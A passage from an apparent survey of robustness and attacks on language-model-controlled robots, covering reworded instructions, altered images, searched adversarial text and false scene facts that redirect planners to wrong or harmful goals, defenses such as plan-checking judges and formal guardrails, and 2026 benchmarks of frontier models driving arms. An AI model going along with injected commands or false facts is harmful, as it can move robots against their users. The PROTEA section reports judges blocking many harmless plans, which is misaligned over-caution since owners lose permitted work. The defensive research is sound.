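| Visual manipulation (pick and place) | 98.7% | 76.7% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Scene understanding | 100% | 100% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.7% |
| Sweep without exceeding | 94.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Pick in order, then restore | 48.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 8.7% |

The average drop was 19.4 percentage points, but this overstates the effect of wording alone, because some of the reworded instructions left out information the robot needed. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge whether each new instruction still contained the same information as the original. In the last task, at most 12% of the instructions passed under any type of rewording, and the researchers note that the new versions tended to omit crucial steps. Without that task, the average drop is about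 13 points.

GPT-4-Turbo may have judged the reworded instructions too strictly. It accepted only 7% of the instructions with new nouns in the scene-understanding task, yet VIMA still succeeded in 90.7% of those runs. The simple rewordings of the first three tasks give the fairest comparison, because GPT-4-Turbo accepted 71% to 79% of them. Success on these tasks fell by 22, 0 and 6 percentage points respectively, so the effect of a paraphrase depends heavily on the task. The pick-and-place instructions identify objects by colour and pattern, and a changed description can send the arm to the wrong object.

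A later version of the paper, *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, reports that simple changes to the input lowered success by 22.2% and 14.6% in two systems. Huang, V B and colleagues note that language models handle paraphrases well in text-only uses, so they suspect the weakness arises where the system turns text into action. That would also fit the drop in VLA models' performance on paraphrased instructions.

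### Altered images

Wu and colleagues also altered VIMA's images. Blur, noise and a colour filter lowered success by at most 2.7 percentage points on the first three tasks. Rotating, cropping or distorting the image lowered it from 98.7% to between 12% and 17% on pick and place, and from 100% to about 6% on scene understanding.

This is likely because VIMA outputs positions. If the image is rotated but the table isn't, the arm reaches for where the object appears to be. A planner that only writes "pick up the mug" could write the same line for a rotated image, so these figures are weak evidence about planning.

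VIMA also receives a segmentation image, in which the simulator labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. When the researchers falsified this scene description by adding a nonexistent object, success on pick and place fell to 68.0%. Adding a white rectangle to the ordinary colour image lowered it only to 96.7%.

### Text found by search

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models*, tested planners that do write out steps. To create 1,000 test cases, they took 100 images of simulated rooms, had a detector list the objects, and had GPT-3.5 write household requests involving them. A program with full access to the model then searched for text that would change the plan when added to the end of the request.

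In half of the cases, the search had to produce any plan unrelated to the request. It succeeded in 100% of these cases with TaPA, a model trained for household planning, 80% with Otter, and 57% with Llama-2-7b-chat. In the other cases, the plan had to include a specific task different from the one requested. When that task was harmless, the success rates were 72% for TaPA, 95% for Otter and 97% for Llama-2-7b-chat. For 50 harmful tasks, they were 22%, 86% and 92%, in the same order.

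These rates are for written plans, and a plan counted if even one step resembled the chosen task. People judged that 81% to 95% of the altered plans with a harmless target could be carried out in the room, but fewer than half of those that were merely unrelated to the request.

The models are now old, and few users could run such a search on a robot's planner. In a 2026 comparison of three newer models, added text of this kind changed the plan as intended in 7% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the simulator. The tasks and scoring differed from those used in 2024, so the results don't show whether models have become more robust.

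### False facts in the scene description

That comparison comes from *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026). They kept the user's request the same and changed a few facts in the scene description, such as an object's attributes, its location or the reported result of an earlier action. Each change was meant to produce a particular wrong outcome, such as the robot picking up a tomato instead of the bread.

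The experiments used three set-ups. ProgPrompt writes household plans as programs, VoxPoser plans arm movements around objects, and AI2-THOR simulates rooms in which a robot can handle objects. The table shows how often the plan adopted the wrong goal and how often the simulation ended with that goal met.

| Model | Set-up | Plan adopted the wrong goal | Robot achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 100% | 47.1% |
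| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 97.4% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 100% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 98.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 91.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 91.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 100% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 100% | 50.5% |

The researchers also added harmless text of similar length and style, and the robots completed the original tasks at least as often as before, so extra text alone doesn't explain the wrong plans.

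In AI2-THOR, Qwen-3.6-Plus and GPT-5.6-luna mostly ignored stray commands but often accepted false facts placed in the same part of the input. Qwen-3.6-Plus adopted the wrong goal in 5.8% of cases when the text was a command and in 100% when it was a false fact. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figures were 6.7% and 47.6%. GPT-5.6-luna was less resistant to commands in VoxPoser, where it followed 81% of them.

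Planners are designed to act on their scene descriptions, so if the mug is described as being in the dishwasher, a planner should send the robot there. A more capable model might detect a contradiction in the description, but it can't detect a consistent falsehood from the text alone. In one set of tests, when the altered facts were allowed to contradict one another, the share of plans with the wrong goal fell from 100% to 37.5%.

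Many wrong plans failed in execution because an object was out of reach, a precondition was false or the plan was poor. These failures offer weak protection because the same problems also stop correct plans. Without any false text, the robots completed only 25% to 70% of their tasks, and the researchers calculated the rates in the table from those completed tasks alone. They also chose wrong goals that were possible in each scene. The table therefore shows what happens once a well-chosen falsehood is in the scene description, but doesn't estimate how often that would occur.

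The researchers also tried one false description on a real humanoid. The robot was supposed to walk a set route and return to its starting point, but it left the route partway and walked towards a computer. Its planner received no camera images, so the researchers wrote the description by hand. The trial confirms that false text can change a physical robot's movements, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone could get such text past the robot's perception software.

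### A second model that checks the plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to look for harmful steps before the robot carries them out. The plan checkers for puzzles look only for broken rules and missed goals.

Harm can be hard to see when it is spread over many steps. A plan might have the robot pour detergent into a glass, do several unrelated chores, and later empty the glass into the coffee maker. PROTEA first removes from the scene description any objects that the plan doesn't involve. It then goes through the actions one at a time, updating a record of each remaining object, so the record should still show detergent in the glass when the robot reaches the coffee maker.

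To test PROTEA, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour into copies of 750 harmless household plans. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full scene description at once. Precision here is the share of rejected plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge rejected.

| Judge | Whole plan at once: precision | Whole plan at once: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
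|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three judges, the step-by-step method caught about as many harmful plans but rejected many more harmless ones. The judges flagged ordinary actions when they were shown in isolation, such as a robot approaching a rubbish bin, turning on a light after another had gone off, or throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

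The method worked better with three judges that had missed many harmful plans when reading each plan whole. Llama 3.3-70B had caught 78.7% of harmful plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Removing irrelevant objects raised their recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and all three got their best overall results with PROTEA. All six judges are older models, so the better of the two methods may be different with current ones.

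Precision doesn't directly give the share of harmless plans that a judge rejects, which is what a robot's owner would notice. That share also depends on the mix of plans in the test:

harmless plans rejected = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (number of harmful plans ÷ number of harmless plans)

Assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini would reject about 7% of the harmless ones when given the whole plan and about 43% with PROTEA. Even 7% is a lot for a household robot. If the robot makes 1,000 harmless plans for every harmful one, Grok-3-mini would block about 70 harmless plans to catch a single harmful plan.

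PROTEA also starts from the robot's own description of the scene. If that description lists the detergent as water, the judge has no basis for flagging the plan. It would also have no basis for stopping the robot from fetching a measuring cup, since that plan is wrong but harmless.

### Safety rules fitted to the surroundings

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks each plan formally instead of relying on judgement. The designer writes general rules in ordinary language. A separate language model then interprets each rule for the robot's current surroundings, using a map of objects, places and the paths between them. This model never receives the user's request, so the request cannot influence the rules.

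Suppose one rule is "Don't put things on hot surfaces" and the map shows a stove that is on. The model might turn the rule into "never put down the mug on the stove", written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually be true. RoboGuard joins the results for all *n* rules into one condition:

φ(safe) = φ(1) and φ(2) and … and φ(*n*)

A conventional program checks the plan's actions in order against this condition. If the plan satisfies it, the robot carries the plan out; otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does.

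Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot, with a planner based on GPT-4o. As a worst case, they focused on requests designed to get past the planner's refusals. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to less than 2.5%. They report no loss of performance on safe plans.

The resulting plan provably always satisfies φ(safe), whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee covers only the formal condition, so it enforces the original rules only if the model translated them correctly. It also depends on an accurate map. If the map omits the stove or lists it as a table, the program will approve a plan to put the mug on the stove. Keeping the user's request away from the rule-writing model doesn't prevent this, because the false information is in the map.

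### Confirming facts with sensors

Catching a false scene description requires checking it against other information. For future work, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose recording where each fact came from, comparing facts across different kinds of sensor data, and verifying them while the robot acts, but they tested none of these methods.

In the mug example, the robot could look into the dishwasher before reaching in, find no mug, and correct the description, wasting only one trip. Checking before acting matters more when a mistake is permanent, so the robot should confirm that the stove is off before it puts a plastic bowl there. The check must also use independent evidence, because if the false sentence came from a detector error, running the same detector on the same image will probably repeat the error.

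Sensor checks can also stop correct plans, because small error rates add up over many facts. If sensor readings wrongly contradict each of ten true facts 2% of the time, independently of the others, the robot will stop about 18% of its correct plans. Requiring a second, independent contradiction of the same fact before stopping would reduce that to about 0.4%.

A camera cannot verify every fact in a scene description. It can confirm that a mug is in the cupboard, but it may not distinguish water from clear detergent in a glass, and it cannot confirm that the user has already had their tea. For facts like these, the robot would need a trustworthy record of who or what supplied them, or it would have to ask.

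## Four frontier language models controlling a simulated robot in 2026

The household planners wrote steps such as "pick up the mug" and left the movement to other software. By autumn 2026, several research groups were letting a language model choose the movements too, with no learned policy between it and the arm. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) compared four models in this role: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon from Google.

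The four models were tested on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with four tracks. The instruction-following track mostly tests whether the robot picks up the object the instruction describes. The spatial reasoning track covers positions, ordering and stacking. The general manipulation track includes opening doors, pouring and scooping. The robustness track repeats the instruction-following tasks with perturbations.

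### From a camera image to a checked movement

A control program called Agent2Act connects the model to the robot. On each turn, it sends the model:

- the benchmark's original instruction;
- current images from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists;
- the measured positions of the arms and grippers;
- a comparison of the last requested movement with the actual one;
- a short history of earlier decisions and their effects.

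The program also describes the coordinate system, the gripper's shape and the camera calibration. The model can request depth readings, to which the simulator adds noise.

To pick up a mug, the model might propose several gripper positions above it, specify an open gripper, and write a prediction of what the next images will show. Agent2Act then uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that would put the gripper in a requested position. It carries out the highest-ranked proposal that the arm can reach for a limited number of steps, then sends the model new images. If no proposal passes, it returns the reasons and the model tries again. The benchmark's rules determine whether the task is complete, even if the model reports otherwise.

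This loop is far slower than a VLA model. In a test on ten tasks, Astra averaged 16.7 decisions and 32.5 minutes per task, or about two minutes per decision.

### Scores on the four tracks

The scores give partial credit for completed stages of a task, so they are not success rates.

| Model | Instruction following | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
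| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6% | 82.5% | 46.7% | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 78.3% | 45.9% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5% | 77.7% | 40.0% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 69.4% | 38.8% | 73.4% | 66.9% |

Each model ran once per case, so repeating the test could easily reverse the order of Opus and Astra, which are 0.3 points apart overall. Argon ran at medium reasoning effort and the others at high, because Argon responded too slowly at high effort for a large test. This setting may partly explain its lower scores.

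### The right object and the wrong grip

Nine of the ten instruction-following tasks require the same movement, picking up an object. They differ in how the instruction identifies the object, for example by colour, number, size or a logical condition. A model that recognises the object and can perform one simple grasp will do well on all nine. The tenth task, straightening an object, also requires turning the wrist, and scores on it ranged from 98% for Astra to 60% for Argon.

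A difficult grasp also caused much of the loss in the spatial reasoning scores. All four models scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they used up their steps on failed attempts to grasp a bowl by the rim. On the other seven spatial tasks, Opus averaged about 94%.

In general manipulation tasks, which require many kinds of grip and movement, the models scored 68% to 86% on opening a door and 75% to 83% on putting a block in a box, but only 5% to 20% on clearing a desktop and at most 7% on continuous sorting. Huang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to a poor understanding of affordances, the ways an object can be held or used. When they told Astra how to grip a pot, it took both handles and held the pot more steadily than with the original instruction.

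The pot is a single example, and such advice probably wouldn't fix every failure. In other trials, Astra grasped an Ethernet plug but could not align it with the port. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported similarly uneven results with a different control program and benchmark, RoboDojo. Astra succeeded in 60% of runs at arranging digits into the largest possible number, compared with 4.7% for the best specialised policy. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which the best policy did in 59.3% of runs.

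### Five perturbations

The robustness track changes one condition at a time and keeps the underlying tasks and layouts the same. The table shows each score, with the drop from the model's unperturbed instruction-following score in brackets.

| Condition | Astra | Sol | Opus | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 99% | 96% | 97% | 86% |
| Background and lighting | 84% (16) | 80% (16) | 81% (16) | 78% (8) |
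| Camera position | 85% (14) | 86% (10) | 77% (20) | 72% (14) |
| Image quality | 68% (32) | 18% (77) | 76% (20) | 60% (26) |
| Wording of the instruction | 86% (13) | 85% (11) | 79% (18) | 77% (9) |
| Initial pose of the robot | 79% (20) | 83% (12) | 84% (13) | 80% (6) |

Poor image quality reduced every model's performance the most, though for Opus a moved camera was almost as bad. The image-quality condition combines lost frames, covered lenses and several kinds of noise, so the results don't show which of them made Sol fail. Across the other four conditions, Sol averaged 83.5%, the same as Astra, so Sol's last place on the robustness track comes entirely from degraded images.

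Changing the arm's initial pose lowered these models' scores by 6 to 20 points, whereas on LIBERO-Plus it made some VLA models fail almost every task. One likely reason is that the language model receives the arm's measured position and works out a new target from it, instead of reproducing movements from demonstrations. The two benchmarks may also have changed the initial pose by different amounts.

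The losses from rewording are harder to explain because the new instructions kept the original meaning, and Huang and colleagues don't offer a reason. They report only one score per type of perturbation, so they don't show how scores change with severity. None of the five types adds false statements to the input, which is the change that misled the household planners.

### A small drop from a low baseline

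When the initial pose changed, Argon lost 6 points and Opus lost 13, but Opus still scored higher, at 84% to 80%. Over all five conditions, Argon has the highest relative robustness of the four models (73.4 ÷ 85.9, or 85%, compared with 81% for Astra), but its average score under perturbation is 7 points below Astra's.

A weak baseline can by itself make a model's drop under perturbation smaller. Suppose one model solves 97 of 100 cases and another solves 86, and the stronger model's three failures are among the weaker model's 14. If a perturbation makes exactly those 14 cases impossible, both models now solve 86, so the stronger model has lost 11 cases and the weaker one none.

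### Specialised policies on the same leaderboard

Policies trained to control robots hold the top two places on the leaderboard that Huang and colleagues compiled. One of them, Paimon, has the highest robustness score listed (0.8653). Scores on that track have risen quickly. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), the report on another of these policies, includes a snapshot in which an entry from early August ranks second with 0.6399.

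| Model | Instruction following | General manipulation | Robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 89.6% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 97% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | 89.1% | 64.4% | 79.8% | 90% |
| DM0.5 | 84.4% | 63.7% | 73.4% | 87% |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | 81.7% | 63.2% | 68.0% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 45.9% | 80.4% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6% | 46.7% | 79.3% | 82% |

Paimon scores about 10 points below Astra without perturbation but 6 points above it with perturbation, so a low baseline can't explain its advantage. Its training may explain it, because the leaderboard lets each policy keep its own training set-up, and a policy trained on moved cameras and noisy images should handle them better. Astra and Opus had no such training for the benchmark and still scored higher on robustness than DM0.5 and GigaBrain-0.7.

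### Removing parts of the control program

A low score can come from the model or from the program that feeds it information and checks its movements. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues changed one part of Agent2Act at a time and ran Astra once on each of ten unperturbed instruction-following tasks.

| Version of the control program | Tasks completed | Decisions per task | Robot steps per task |
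|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 118.8 |
| No feedback on movement errors | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146.0 |
| No depth readings | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158.2 |
| No description of the gripper | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 186.6 |
| Approximate movements allowed | 10 of 10 | 46.9 | 159.5 |

The differences in completed tasks are too small to rank the parts. A robot that succeeds 85% of the time would complete seven or fewer tasks in about 18% of ten-task tests. The extra decisions are better evidence that the information helps, although failed runs tend to be long, which raises the average number of decisions.

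Removing the history had a clearer effect, with successes falling from four to two on four layouts of the block-in-box task. In both failures, Astra picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempts to place it. The two successful runs took about as long in total as they had with the history. Depth also seemed to matter on a real robot, an ARX Lift2, where Astra failed to fold a towel from colour images alone but succeeded with a depth sensor.

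The complete program failed only one task, straightening an object, on which Astra had scored 98% in the main evaluation. Every version with the strict inverse-kinematics check failed this task in this test. Astra succeeded when the program allowed approximate movements and when Astra set the joint angles directly. Each version had only one run, so this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the program was rejecting movements that would have worked.

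The choice of model matters at least as much. Sol and Opus used the same control program, but Sol scored 18% on degraded images and Opus scored 76%. On RoboDojo, Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same interface, and Astra succeeded in 22.48% of runs, DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% and GPT-5.5 in 0.88%. A good control program evidently can't make up for a weak model, though it can make a large difference with a strong one. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) concludes that a well-designed program, examples in the prompt and enough steps can bring Astra close to the maximum on many benchmarks.

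None of the removal tests included a perturbation, so they don't show whether feedback or history would protect a robot from noisy images. Zhang and colleagues came closer with a small experiment on eight layouts of a pick-up task that Astra had already solved, running each layout once per perturbation. Astra succeeded in all eight with the images upside down, in three with only the right wrist camera, and in three when a random error averaging 10 cm shifted every movement. In one of the successes with shifted movements, Astra's first attempt landed far to the right of the object, and it corrected its aim until the grasp worked. One of the single-camera failures became a success when the researchers allowed more steps, so limits set by the control program can also affect measured robustness.

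### Independent tests on real arms

Because Huang and colleagues designed Agent2Act and intend to use their findings to improve RoboColiseum, results from other teams are more valuable. Several teams have tested the same models on real arms but did not repeat the five perturbations.

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including all four from RoboColiseum, on a two-armed robot. Each model had 20 trials on each of six tasks, with up to 40 actions per trial. The best average scores, again with partial credit, were between 45% and 48%, and the models rarely completed a whole task. Argon, which came last of the four in RoboColiseum, came first here at high reasoning effort, 0.13 points ahead of Opus. This fits the suspicion that medium effort held it back in RoboColiseum, but the tasks and the control program were also different. GPT-6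 Astra graded the recordings, including those of its own trials.

All four models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of these trials, so their scores of zero on bowl stacking in RoboColiseum must depend partly on the robot, the bowls, the control program or the number of steps allowed. The stronger models compensated better for the real arms' sagging and for a camera angle that made positions hard to judge. When they failed, it was usually after a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

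In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite its name, operators chose tasks in homes, offices, factories and other real settings and compared two systems at a time without knowing which was which. In 901 comparisons between a language model and a VLA model, the language model got further in 394, the VLA model got further in 265, and 242 were ties. On average, Astra and Opus were each ahead by 11 to 12 percentage points of task progress, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. But no system of either kind completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category. The VLA models did far better on fixed tasks after training on 100 demonstrations per task, with π0.5 succeeding in 84% of trials on one type of arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot.

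*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 40% of real-robot trials without demonstrations. It was reliable at basic picking and placing but failed every trial of some tasks that required precise alignment. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot test early because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged the hardware.
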